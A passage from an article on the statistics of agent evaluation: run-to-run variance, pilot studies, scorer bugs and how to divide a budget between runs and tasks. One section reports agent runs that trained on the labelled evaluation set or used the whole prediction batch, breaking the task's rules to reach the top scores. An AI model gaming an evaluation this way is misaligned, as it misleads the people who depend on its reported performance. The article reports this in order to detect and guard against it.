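| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 49 | 0.7441 | 0.7437 | 0.0109 |
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 51 | 0.7456 | 0.7462 | 0.0125 |

The six means differ by at most 0.0095, less than the median run-to-run standard deviation of 0.0107. But every valid run beat the starting program, the weakest by only 0.0007. A team could therefore have learned from one valid run that at least one of these pairings could improve its program.

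To test how well three runs rank the pairings, the researchers compared every set of three valid runs from one pairing with every such set from another on the same model. The pairing with the lower mean in the table ranked higher in 28% to 44% of these comparisons.

The normal distribution gives nearly the same figures. With DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, pi led OpenCode by 0.0053. The difference between two three-run means has a standard deviation of

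√( (0.0125² + 0.0096²)/3 ) = 0.0091,

so the true gap is only 0.58 standard deviations, and the wrong scaffold wins 28% of the time. Between pi and Hermes the gap was 0.0015, and the same calculation gives 44%. In that case it isn't certain which scaffold is the weaker one, because even with about 50 runs each, a gap of 0.0015 is only 0.6 standard errors. The 44% is how often three runs disagree with the larger study, which may itself have the order wrong.

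Hermes and OpenCode on GLM-5.3 Flash show how fragile such a ranking can be, because their order by mean is the reverse of their order by median. Hermes's mean is below its median because its weaker runs fall further from the middle than its stronger ones. The two agents' means differ by only about one standard error. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% power would take roughly 400 runs of each agent, by the usual approximation.

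### A difference the study could detect

A study that finds no clear difference between agents may have been unable to detect one. The third study tested for this by running the same three scaffolds 52 times each on GLM-5.3, a larger model from the same family as GLM-5.3 Flash, and comparing the results with the existing Flash runs.

Across the three scaffolds, the larger model's 144 valid runs scored 0.0091 higher on average than the smaller model's 150 (95% confidence interval 0.0066 to 0.0115), a difference of 7.1 standard errors. But if a team had run each model once with the same scaffold, the smaller model would have scored higher 28% of the time.

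Both figures are correct because they describe different quantities. The standard error falls as the number of runs grows, and with about 150 runs per model it was 0.0013. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.0147 (√2 × 0.0104), however many runs the team makes. A gain of 0.0091 is 0.62 standard deviations, so if scores are normally distributed, the worse model would come out ahead in about 27% of single-run comparisons. Comparing averages of three runs per model would reduce that to about 14%.

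The gain also varied by scaffold. It was 0.0152 with pi, 0.0067 with Hermes and 0.0055 with OpenCode, so a test with one scaffold would have given a poor estimate for another. The researchers had not planned to compare these gains, and they treat the pattern as something to test in a new study.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated how many runs a team would need for an 80% chance of detecting gaps as large as the ones they observed.

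| Comparison | Observed gap | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model against smaller model | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Widest gap between scaffolds on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Widest gap between scaffolds on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.0053 | 66 |
| Widest gap between scaffolds on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

Even 52 runs per pairing were too few for the last two comparisons.

### Choosing a program and ranking agents

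The same data strongly support making a few runs when a team wants a better flight-delay program and doesn't need to know which agent is best. The team can run one agent three times, reject any program that breaks the rules, and keep the one with the best score on the evaluation set. The researchers used their 312 runs to calculate how this policy would have performed. The median holdout score rose from 0.7412 with one run to 0.7493 with three, a gain of 0.0081 (95% interval 0.0063 to 0.0098). Ten runs raised it to 0.7548.

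We would expect a gain of this size from the run-to-run spread. The best of three runs falls below a given level only if all three do. Since 0.794³ is one half, the median best-of-three score is the level that 79.4% of single runs fall below. For a normal distribution, that level is 0.82 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.0088 here. Extra attempts are therefore worth making because of the same spread that makes agents hard to rank. They help most at the low end of the scores, where the score that 95% of delivered programs exceed rose from 0.7220 to 0.7355 with three attempts.

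Choosing a program takes fewer runs than ranking two agents because the three candidate programs already exist and the team can measure each one accurately. To rank the agents, the team has to estimate each one's average performance over runs it hasn't made, and any single run can easily be 0.01 away from that average.

Several attempts with a weaker model can also do about as well as one attempt with a better model. Three attempts with GLM-5.3 Flash had a median result of 0.7473, while one attempt with GLM-5.3 had a median of 0.7482. At list prices, the three attempts cost about a fifth as much.

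*Automating ML for Science* (2026) also uses the best of several runs to look for new insights into scientific problems, and explicitly not to compare agents. A best-of-three score can still be used to compare agents if users will make three attempts and keep the best, but then it measures the agent and the selection together, and it has its own error. Three runs of an agent produce only one best-of-three score, so they count as one observation in that comparison.

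The policy also depends on recognizing the best attempt. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) ran nine configurations three times on each of 65 tasks. The mean score was 34.8, but taking the best of the three runs on each task gave 53.7. Those best runs were chosen by their final scores, so a user would get the full benefit only with an equally good way to identify the best attempt.

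On the flight task, the evaluation set ranked a pairing's runs almost the same way as the holdout did, with a correlation of 0.99 between the rankings. Choosing on the holdout itself would have added at most 0.00005 to the mean score. The choice of set matters more on other tasks. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on *MLE-Bench* in which choosing the final submission by its test score, which a real competitor cannot see, raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points over choosing by validation score.

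Noise in the scoring is another obstacle. *Accelerate Bench* judged 173 finished submissions twice, and ten changed between correct and incorrect. It attributes about a third of the variance between whole runs to judging, though this share is very uncertain with three runs per agent. A team choosing among programs on this benchmark should score the leading ones again before keeping one.

### The highest scores broke the rules

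Selecting runs by score alone would have been a more serious mistake on the flight task. In the second study, five runs added the labelled evaluation set to their training data and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293 on the holdout. Another five calculated features from the whole batch of flights they had to predict, so each flight's prediction depended on the others. These ten runs produced the seven highest scores in the study. The best valid run scored 0.7695.

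Four of the five runs that trained on the evaluation set came from Hermes on GLM-5.3 Flash. A team that ran that pairing three times would get at least one such run 21% of the time, since 1 − (48/52)³ = 0.21. If the team looked only at scores, it would probably keep that run, because training on the evaluation answers gives a program an advantage when it is scored on them.

None of these runs had access to the holdout, so their high scores may reflect a real benefit from using more data than the rules allowed. Including them barely changes the comparison of averages, with the six means spanning 0.0098 instead of 0.0095. But the violations matter a great deal to anyone who keeps the top result, so Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka advise checking every attempt against the rules before ranking any of them. They found the violations by tracing how each program used its data and reading the code wherever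 the trace looked suspicious. It would be safer to keep the evaluation answers behind a scoring service, where the agent could not train on them.

### How far the results apply

These figures all come from one task and one dataset, and they changed when the researchers retrained the finished programs and tested them on a million flights from 2007. The 446 valid programs' average gain over the starting program fell from 0.0280 to 0.0092, and 33 of them now scored below the starting program. The benefit of choosing the best of three attempts fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022, because the program that does best on 2006 flights is often not the best on 2007 flights. Ranking was no easier, since the run-to-run standard deviation was 0.0060 and the six means spanned only 0.0021.

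The evidence for the selection policy is also weaker than a planned experiment would provide, because the researchers specified the policy after scoring the runs.

The models ran on hosted services that could change at any time, which matters most for the comparison of the larger and smaller models because the two sets of runs took place on consecutive days. But a service change is unlikely to explain the gain. The larger model's scores were steady from the first half of its runs to the second, and the first study, which ran both models on the same day, found a similar gain of 0.0075. That earlier gain is weak confirmation because it was only 1.7 standard errors from zero.

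A study of one task also cannot show how agents compare across many. A benchmark with more tasks and fewer runs of each is better for that, though it too can fail to separate agents with similar scores. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models five times on 100 software tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The next model was a further 17 points behind.

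The estimates of 39 to 113 runs are probably too low for a team starting a new comparison. They are based on the widest gap between scaffolds on each model, which the researchers picked after seeing the results, and the widest of several noisy gaps tends to exaggerate the true difference. The researchers recommend basing the number of runs on the smallest difference that would change the team's decision.

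## What a pilot is for

To calculate how many runs a full study needs, a team must know the run-to-run standard deviation and judge the smallest difference that would matter to its decision. The standard deviation has to come from data, and a pilot can provide a rough estimate. More basically, a pilot can show whether the study will work at all.

Leon, Davis and Kraemer (2011) write in *The role and interpretation of pilot studies in clinical research* that a pilot can test the feasibility of recruitment, randomization, assessment procedures and the new treatment, but is not a study for testing hypotheses. A pilot for an agent evaluation can similarly test whether the harness (the software that runs the agent and records the results) and the scorer work, and whether the agent passes or fails nearly every task. It can also show what a run costs, how long it takes, how often it crashes and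 roughly how much scores vary.

With an operational gate, the team uses the answers to decide whether the full study can begin. For example, the gate might require the scorer to agree with hand checks on 95% of attempts. With a performance gate, the team compares the agent's performance with a threshold, as the team in the opening example did. If the pilot fails an operational gate, the team repairs the fault and repeats the pilot, which takes a little time, but if the agent fails a performance gate, the team drops it and may never learn that it was good.

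### Testing the scorer

Extra runs do not expose a broken scorer. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes a fault that went unnoticed through 4,320 attempts at tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer by changing records in a database. The benchmark's scoring function compares the agent's final database with the one a reference solution would produce. To build the reference database, it resets the database, runs the reference solution and leaves the result in place. This is harmless in the benchmark's own program, which never reads the database again. But Chen's harness scored each attempt separately after the session ended, so it compared the reference solution's result with itself.

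The recorded success rate was 94.3%, but it fell to 65.5% when Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database. The fault also distorted the ranking, because it had added 34 points to one agent's score and only 24 to another's. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from first place to third.

A pilot could have caught this fault without calling a model. One check is to score an attempt in which the agent changes nothing and says goodbye. That attempt should fail, but the faulty set-up gave it a pass on the database check. Another is to score the same finished attempt twice, which should give the same result but here did not. A third check, that the reference solution passes, guards against a scorer that is too strict.

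Automatic checks also miss some defects. Chen planted defects of seven types in three scorers, and a set of eight checks caught 54 of the 57 that demonstrably changed the scorer's behaviour. The three it missed, one in each scorer, were all of the type that conceals the scorer's own errors. Someone should therefore also read a random sample of attempts and score them without seeing the automatic verdicts. If the two scores agree on all of 30 attempts, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, since 0.905³⁰ is about 5%. To show with the same confidence that the scorer agrees more than 95% of the time, a team needs agreement on all of 59 attempts.

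### A procedure for the pilot

The cheapest checks should come first, so that a fault costs as little as possible.

1. Score the reference solution, an empty attempt and one finished attempt twice. Continue only if every verdict is right.
2. Run the agent once on a random sample of tasks and compare the scorer with about 60 hand checks, covering both passes and failures. Find the cause of every disagreement.
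3. Count the attempts that ended without a valid score and sort them by cause. Compare the share caused by infrastructure with a limit fixed beforehand.
4. Record the cost and duration of every attempt. Multiply the averages by the planned number of attempts and compare the totals with the budget, then read the longest attempts to see whether the time limit is cutting off useful work.
5. Run the whole task set three times and count the tasks that the agent always passes or always fails. If these are nearly all the tasks, choose a different task set, because this one leaves little room for agents to differ.
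6. Estimate the run-to-run standard deviation and its uncertainty.
7. Put the pilot data through the complete analysis program, including the final decision rule.

The fifth step checks the task set as a whole, and its results are not a reason to delete individual tasks. An agent that solves a task 70% of the time passes it in all three runs 34% of the time, so three passes do not show that the task is too easy.

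The last step can reveal mistakes in the plan itself. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (Lu, 2026) reports on a project in which an autonomous research agent tested ways of making language models smaller. Two of its plans called for a million tokens of text from a dataset split that held about 250,000, and one named a model that did not exist. External review missed the dataset error, which was discovered only when the agent ran the pilots.

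### How well a few runs measure the spread

For three normally distributed scores, the observed variance divided by the true variance follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The probability that this ratio is below *x* is

1 − e⁻ˣ,

so it lies between 0.025 and 3.69 in 95% of studies. Turned round, the true variance is between 0.27 and 40 times the observed one, and the true standard deviation is between 0.52 and 6.3 times the observed one.

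The number of runs a study needs is proportional to the variance, so it is uncertain by the same factors of 0.27 to 40. In the opening example, with the observed standard deviation of 1.44 points, a study needs about eight runs of each agent to detect a 2-point difference with 80% power. Across the interval for the true standard deviation, the number needed ranges from two or three runs of each agent to more than 300.

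This error more often makes the full study too small than too large. By the formula above, a standard deviation estimated from three runs is below the true value 63% of the time. It is less than half the true value 22% of the time, and a team that relied on it then would plan less than a quarter of the runs it needs.

The table shows how the uncertainty shrinks. Each figure is a multiple of the value calculated from the observed standard deviation.

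| Pilot runs | True standard deviation (95% interval) | Runs needed (95% interval) | Standard deviation at 80% upper limit | Runs needed at 80% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.27 to 40 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.36 to 8.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.47 to 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0.71 to 1.7 | 0.50 to 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 | 0.63 to 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

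Most of the improvement in a pilot's estimate of variance comes before the tenth run. A common rule in clinical research asks for 12 participants per group, and *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* explains that the rule is based on how precisely the variance can be estimated from 12 people, not on power to detect an effect. Twelve has no special advantage over 10. Even after 30 runs, the largest plausible size for the full study is almost three times the smallest.

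The last two columns apply a remedy from Browne's *On the use of a pilot sample for sample size determination* (1995), which is to plan with an upper confidence limit for the standard deviation instead of the observed value. Browne's simulations indicated that an 80% limit gives a large enough study at least 80% of the time, and Kieser and Wassmer later examined the method analytically. With three pilot runs, the opening example would then need 37 runs of each agent instead of eight. If ten pilot runs had shown the same standard deviation, it would need 14, so seven more pilot runs would save 23 runs of each agent.

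Pass/fail tasks offer a cheaper way to measure the spread, provided that chance acts separately on each task. The team counts the tasks with mixed results over three runs. A task that the agent solves with probability *p* gives mixed results with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*), which is three times what it contributes to the sum in the formula for the run-to-run standard deviation. If *K* of *N* tasks are mixed, the estimate is therefore

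√(*K*/3) / *N*.

With 150 of the 500 tasks passing in some pilot runs and failing in others, the estimated run-to-run standard deviation of the overall score is 1.4 points. The count of 150 has a standard deviation of at most about 12, so the 95% interval for the estimate is roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points. The three overall scores alone gave an interval of 0.75 to 9 points.

This shortcut misses anything that affects many tasks at once, such as a slow server, and differences between separately trained agents. Measuring those effects requires repeating the whole run or the training, which gives the wider intervals in the table.

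### Why the observed difference should not decide

The difference observed between agents in a pilot with three runs of each is a poor basis for deciding whether a full study is worthwhile or how large to make it. Kraemer and colleagues (2006) warned in *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* that researchers who use pilot results this way will most likely abandon studies worth doing and make the remaining ones too small.

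A small pilot can lead a team to drop a better agent or overestimate its improvement. Suppose a new agent is truly 2 points better, which is the smallest difference that matters, and the run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points. With three runs of each agent, the observed difference has a standard error of 1.2 points. A team that continues only if it observes at least 2 points will drop this agent half the time. When it does continue, the observed difference averages 3 points, because pilots that underestimated the improvement were excluded. Planning for a 3-point difference calls for four runs of each agent, instead of the nine needed for a 2-point difference, and four runs have about a 47% chance of detecting the true difference. Across both stages, the team finds the improvement less than a quarter of the time.

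Bad luck in a pilot is harder to correct than good luck. A candidate that does well by chance goes on to the full study, which will probably expose the false lead. One that does badly by chance isn't tested again, so the error stays in the team's records as a method that didn't work.

Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, notes that a pilot gives some idea of the difference a larger study may find, but cannot show which difference is worth finding. That depends on what would change the decision. Sim also reports simulations by Westlund and Stuart in which a pilot led to a main trial only if the observed effect exceeded 0.25 standard deviations. In these simulations, 19% of pilots led to a trial when the treatment had no effect, and 19% wrongly prevented one when the true effect was 0.5 standard deviations.

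Using a confidence interval instead of the observed difference doesn't make the decision reliable. In Sim's simulation of 20 pilots with the same true effect, which was well above the smallest important effect, only 11 had an interval entirely above that minimum. A weaker rule requires only that the interval include the minimum. But when the observed effect is below the minimum, a smaller pilot is perversely more likely to pass, because its interval is wider.

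Sim supports using a small pilot's standard deviation but not its effect estimate, even though both are equally imprecise, because errors in the standard deviation are easier to correct. Researchers can inflate the estimate beforehand, as Browne does, and revise the planned sample size as data come in. If an error in the effect estimate leads them to cancel the study, it usually goes uncorrected.

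Some researchers do use the effect observed in a small trial to decide whether to run a larger one. *Effect of bottled fluoridated water to prevent dental caries in primary teeth*, a trial protocol, rules out a definitive trial if a smaller trial without serious flaws shows no benefit or a harmful effect. If the definitive trial goes ahead, its size is based on the observed effect. The first rule is fairly safe in the agent example, where the observed difference would be zero or less only 5% of the time. The second rule has the fault that Kraemer and colleagues describe.

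A lenient threshold is a compromise. *The statistical interpretation of pilot trials* cites proposals to test for an effect in a pilot with a false-positive rate of 20% or 25% instead of the usual 5%. For the agent that is truly 2 points better, a 25% rate means continuing after any observed gain above 0.8 points. The team would then drop this agent 17% of the time instead of 50%, but would run a full study on a quarter of the agents with no real improvement. This is reasonable for a team with fifty candidate prompts and no budget to test them all, as long as it records the dropped prompts as untested, not as failures.

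### Progression criteria with known error rates

A decision based on a pilot can be reliable if the pilot is large enough for that decision. Clinical researchers use rules called "progression criteria" to decide whether to move on to the main trial. The *CONSORT 2010 statement* on pilot trials, a reporting guideline, quotes a trial whose criteria included at least 70% of doctors attending all three workshops and less than 10% of data missing from each questionnaire. Unless someone calculates the sample size, nobody knows how often such thresholds lead to the wrong decision.

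*Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs* (Lewis, Bromley and colleagues, 2021) shows how to calculate the size of a pilot. The researchers planning a trial set a red level, at or below which the trial should stop, and a green level, at or above which it can go ahead. Results in between are amber and call for changes to the plan. The pilot is large enough if it has a high probability of ruling out the red level when the true rate is at the green level.

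In one clinical example, the pilot's outcome is the share of patients who receive the treatment as intended. A share of 50% or less is red, and 75% or more is green. With a 5% false-positive rate and 90% power, the pilot needs about 34 patients. Up to 17 successes are red, 18 to 25 are amber, and 26 or more are green.

The 90% applies to ruling out red, not to landing in green. If the true rate is exactly 75%, the pilot shows 26 or more successes only about half the time. A team that wants a single go/no-go rule should use the point at which the test rules out red, which is 22 successes out of 33 in the exact calculation by Lewis and colleagues.

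The same tables work for an agent pilot. Suppose a team would start the full study if 90% of attempts ended with a valid score, but not if only 80% did. It needs 112 attempts and should go ahead if at least 97 are valid. One pass through a 500-task benchmark provides more than enough attempts, but if a server failure affects many of them at once, they provide less information than the same number of independent attempts would.

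Lewis and colleagues judge a pilot with several criteria by its worst result, which makes it harder for a sound study to pass. Such a study would pass all of three independent criteria 73% of the time if each had 90% power, and all of five only 33% of the time if each had 80% power. A team with several operational gates should therefore give each one about 95% power.

Lewis and colleagues limit their method to questions of feasibility, where the differences are large enough for a small sample to detect. They accept that a pilot should not test the treatment's effect. A team could use the same arithmetic to compare performance, but detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs of each agent, and a pilot of that size is already the full study.

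### Three recent pilots

Chen's study also used a pilot to drop one agent from an experiment. The experiment tested whether the simulated customer's language affects how often an agent collapses into very short replies without using any tools. The dropped agent, from another company, had collapsed in none of 120 pilot attempts, which triggered a stopping rule written beforehand.

If the attempts were independent, zero collapses in 120 puts the true collapse rate below 2.5% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 1%, giving this agent the 600 attempts per language that the remaining agent received would have produced about six collapses per language, too few to detect even a doubling reliably. The pilot therefore justified not spending the money, because it showed that collapses were too rare to compare across languages. Chen notes that it did not show that language has no effect on this agent,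 and that the finding still lacks confirmation on an independent model.

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested whether a tax calculation is better done by one agent or divided among several. A rule-based program supplied the correct answers for 40 invented cases, and Santos checked a sample by hand, including at least one of each of the four case types. He tuned the single agent's prompt on eight separate cases so the tuning could not inflate its score. Every configuration then attempted each case five times.

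Configurations with two and three workers were each right 83% of the time, compared with 72% for one worker and 77% for five. The 6-point lead over five workers did not meet the threshold Santos had set in advance. He calls the result directional and says it is not evidence against a middle number of workers being best.

That is a fair reading, since 6 points is between two and three of the 40 cases. The 1,000 runs in the main comparison cover only those 40 cases. Santos still ends with a rule of thumb for dividing the work in two, which is best treated as a hypothesis for a larger study.

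Lu's project set the strictest gate of the three. One of the ideas under test was a mathematical rotation of a model's weights that should allow many of them to be removed with little loss of quality. To pass, the rotation had to beat a standard alternative by "three sigma" over three seeds of each method, which Lu translates as a *t* statistic of at least 4.5. The statistic is the observed difference divided by its estimated standard error, so if *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two observed standard deviations, the difference must be at least

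4.5 √( (*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/3 ).

If both equal the true standard deviation σ, the observed difference has to reach 3.7σ, so a true difference of 3σ will usually fail. The table gives the probability of passing when scores are normally distributed and both methods have the same standard deviation.

| True difference | Probability of passing |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| 1σ | 4% |
| 2σ | 17% |
| 3σ | 40% |
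| 4σ | 65% |
| 5σ | 85% |

The true difference must be 4.7σ for an agent to have an 80% chance of passing. If σ, the run-to-run standard deviation, is 1.5 points, that is 7 points, and an agent that is truly 2 points better would pass 7% of the time. A team that used this gate to choose agents would rarely adopt a useless one but would reject nearly all ordinary improvements.

The gate did little harm in Lu's own test because the predicted gain was large, at about 20 points. The rotation was predicted to let 55% to 75% of the weights be removed, against 35% to 55% for the alternative. The measured shares were 5.4% for the rotation and 5.1% for the alternative. The rotation's standard deviation was 0.4 points and the alternative hardly varied, so the gate would have detected a true gain of 1.4 points about 80% of the time. Even if the true standard deviation were 6.3 times as large, the gate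 would have detected a gain of 8.5 points about as often. The pilot therefore rules out the predicted gain but not a gain of half a point.

A strict threshold also doesn't help when the seeds vary the wrong thing. Another of Lu's checks tested for a correlation between two measurements across the 24 layers of a model. The correlation was 0.52, above the required 0.40, and the test based on seeds gave a *t* of 177.6. But the seeds barely changed the result, so their agreement was no evidence that the pattern would hold beyond these layers. Treating the layers as the unit of replication gave only 2.66 standard errors, short of three sigma.

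Lu later found that, on average, 84% of the positions used in one of the measurements were padding, filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length. Without the padding, the correlation was 0.05. Looking at a few inputs by hand would have been a better use of the pilot than the significance test.

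## Choosing the number of tasks and the number of runs

More runs and more tasks reduce different errors, so a team has to decide what its result will be about before choosing either number. A narrow claim covers only the tasks in the set, which is enough for a team that reruns the same 50 tasks after every change to its agent to check that nothing has broken. A wider claim covers the kind of task the set represents, such as the bug reports customers will file next month.

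*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the wider claim by treating the questions in a test as random draws from an infinite, unseen population, and the score as an estimate of the average over that population. Anthropic's summary of the paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), explains that the conclusions should then generally hold for a new test whose questions have the same distribution of difficulty. The assumption is generous, because people usually pick benchmark tasks for their quality or convenience rather than at random. The standard error doesn't account for any difference in kind between a company's own bug reports and the benchmark's.

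*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays completed benchmark records in different orders to find how many tasks settle a comparison between two agents. It states that the result does not estimate performance on future tasks.

### Two sources of error

Each task has a true solve rate for a given agent, which is the share of successes in an endless series of attempts. The between-task variance *B* is the variance of these rates across tasks. The within-task variance *W* is the variance of a single attempt's score around the task's own rate, averaged over tasks. For a pass/fail task with solve rate *p*, it is *p*(1 − *p*). By Miller's decomposition, the average score over *n* tasks with *K* runs each has a standard error given by

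SE² = (*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*.

For a fixed task set, the first term drops out because every repetition of the study would use the same tasks, leaving *W*/(*nK*). *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) applies the same two levels to agents and notes that the decomposition also works for partial-credit scores if their variance is finite.

Suppose *B* is 0.15 and *W* is 0.10. For pass/fail tasks, *B* + *W* always equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the overall pass rate, so these values describe an agent that passes half of its runs.

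| Tasks | Runs of each | Attempts | Standard error, wider claim | Standard error, these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.1 points | 4.5 points |
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 6.1 points | 2.6 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 5.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points | 2.2 points |

Going from one run to ten cuts the error of the narrow claim by two thirds, but cuts the error of the wider claim by only a fifth. With 50 tasks, the wider claim's error stays above 5.5 points no matter how many runs the team makes. Running 200 tasks once each gives a much smaller error for the wider claim than running 50 tasks ten times, and takes fewer than half as many attempts.

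The opening example shows the same gap. Its three runs over 500 tasks had a standard deviation of 1.44 points, so *W* is about 0.10 and *B* about 0.13 if chance acts separately on each task. The standard error is 0.8 points for those 500 tasks, but 1.8 points for similar tasks in general.

If the total number of attempts, *nK*, is fixed, adding tasks shrinks the first term of the formula and leaves the second unchanged. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises using every available task before repeating any. In its example, a team has 400 attempts and the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance. Running 100 tasks four times each then gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. Running 400 tasks once each would lower it by a further 47%.

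Extra runs can replace some tasks but not all of them. With the variances in the table, a standard error of 2 points for the wider claim requires 625 tasks run once each or about 460 tasks run three times each. With fewer than 375 tasks, no number of runs is enough.

A common mistake is to treat all *nK* attempts as independent and compute the standard error as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*nK*)). For ten runs of 50 tasks, this gives 2.2 percentage points, which is too small for a claim about similar tasks in general and too large for a claim about these 50 tasks. Miller warns against the formula because repeated answers to one question are not independent draws. Mustahsan and colleagues include it in their recommendations, but their own results show why it should not be used for the general claim. They report a 95% interval of 68.9% to 85.8% for GPT-5 on 50 questions with 64 attempts each, whereas the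 formula would have given 75.9% to 78.8%.

Setting the temperature to 0 to remove *W*, instead of adding runs, may not improve precision, as Miller shows with a simple case. Suppose the questions are true/false and the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Then *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so every solve rate becomes 0 or 1, which makes *W* zero and *B* 1/4. The total is 1/4 in both cases, so a single run is no more precise than before, and further runs can no longer improve the precision.

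### Estimating the two variances

A team needs at least two runs of each task to separate *B* from *W*. It computes the variance of the scores within each task, dividing by *K* − 1, and averages these values over tasks to get *W*. It then computes the variance of the task averages. That variance is larger than *B* because an average of a few runs still contains noise, so the team subtracts *W*/*K*. If three runs of each task give a *W* of 0.10 and the task averages have a variance of 0.183, then *B* is 0.183 − 0.10/3, or about 0.15.

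### When to repeat a task instead of adding one

Using more tasks is the better choice when they are free, as when a team has so far run only part of a large benchmark. Writing a new task can cost far more than running an old one. If a new task costs *c* and a run costs *r*, then *n* tasks with *K* runs each cost *n*(*c* + *Kr*). Multiplying this by the squared standard error removes *n* and gives

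(*B* + *W*/*K*)(*c* + *Kr*) = *Bc* + *Wr* + *BrK* + *Wc*/*K*.

Only the last two terms depend on *K*. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

*K* = √( (*c*/*r*) × (*W*/*B*) ).

Suppose a new task costs $120 in engineering time and each run costs $5. With the variances above, the best *K* is √(24 × 2/3), or 4. A budget of $7,000 then covers 50 tasks with four runs each, and the standard error for the wider claim is 5.9 points. With the same budget, 56 tasks with one run each would give an error of 6.7 points, and 41 tasks with ten runs each would give 6.2. Any *K* from two to eight gives an error within about 3% of the lowest possible.

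If the team expects to test ten agents on the same tasks, the cost of each task falls to $12 per agent, and the best *K* falls to about 1.3. A benchmark intended for reuse should therefore have many tasks, even if each agent attempts each one only once.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks makes extra runs more useful, because part of the between-task variance cancels when the same tasks are hard for both agents. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on many tests and found that variation in a model's answers to the same question typically added more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question could therefore raise power considerably.

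The variances in the example lead to the same result. Anthropic reports that frontier models' scores on the same questions have correlations of 0.3 to 0.7. At a correlation of 0.5, the true difference between two such agents has a variance of only 0.05 across tasks, while the agents' within-task variances add up to 0.20. On 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 7.1 points with one run of each agent, 4.8 with three and 3.7 with ten. At the costs above, the best number of runs rises from four to about seven. If extra tasks cost nothing, running 200 tasks once would still give a smaller standard error than running 50 tasks four times (3.5 points compared with 4.5).

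### Putting the runs where the noise is

For a narrow claim, a team can also give some tasks more runs than others. A second run of a task that the agent always solves adds no information. The best allocation, known as Neyman allocation, makes the number of runs of each task proportional to the standard deviation of its score.

Suppose the agent always gets the same result on 30 of 50 tasks and solves each of the other 20 half the time. The average within-task variance is again 0.10, and running every task three times takes 150 attempts and gives a standard error of 2.6 points. Running the 30 steady tasks once and the 20 unsteady ones six times also takes 150 attempts, but reduces the standard error to 1.8 points. The team must then average the runs within each task before averaging over tasks, or each unsteady task will count six times as much as a steady one.

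*JustRUA* (2026), a study of GPT-6 agents that control robots, set the number of attempts at each of its 42 tasks according to how much that task's scores varied. The researchers first ran the whole set eight times to measure this variation. Their final design used one attempt at each of 19 tasks and repeated attempts at the other 23, for a total of 111 attempts. A bootstrap estimate showed less variation in the overall score than three attempts at every task would have given, and that would have taken 126 attempts.

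The saving depends on knowing which tasks are noisy. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* tests a similar allocation using variances from completed records, and notes that a live study would have to get them from a pilot or earlier results. Running the whole set eight times is a lot of work to save 15 attempts once, but reasonable for a team that will test dozens of designs. A three-run pilot is a poor guide, because a noisy task can give the same result three times. The method also does little for the wider claim, since it would lower that standard error only from 6.1 to 5.8 points in the 50-task example.

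### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, combines the two variances into one number:

ICC = *B* / (*B* + *W*).

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of a single attempt's variance that comes from differences between tasks. In the example it is 0.15/0.25, or 0.6. For the wider claim, running each task *K* times instead of once multiplies the squared standard error by ICC + (1 − ICC)/*K*. Repeated runs therefore help a good deal when the ICC is low and hardly at all when it is high.

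Researchers in psychology and medicine have long used the ICC to judge whether repeated measurements agree. Mustahsan and colleagues applied it to agents on GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tool use, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. In most cases they ran each question 64 times. On GAIA's easiest level, GPT-5 had an ICC of 0.774, so running each question three times instead of once would lower the standard error of its score by only 8%. On the hardest level, GPT-4o had an ICC of 0.304, and the same change would lower the standard error by 27%.

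They found that the estimated ICC settled after 8 to 16 trials per question on the two easier levels of GAIA and after about 32 on the hardest. These trial counts are for estimating the ICC and don't show how many runs a comparison of agents needs. They are also higher than necessary, because the published formula for the between-task variance doesn't subtract *W*/*K*. It therefore counts noise in the task averages as differences between tasks, which inflates the ICC when there are few trials. GPT-4o's estimate on the easiest level fell from 0.648 with two trials to 0.561 with 64. With the subtraction, the estimates are 0.573 and 0.558, so two trials would have given nearly the same result as 64. The correction works less well on the hardest level, where it gives 0.20 with two trials and 0.30 with 64, because that level's 26 questions are too few for a precise estimate from two trials.

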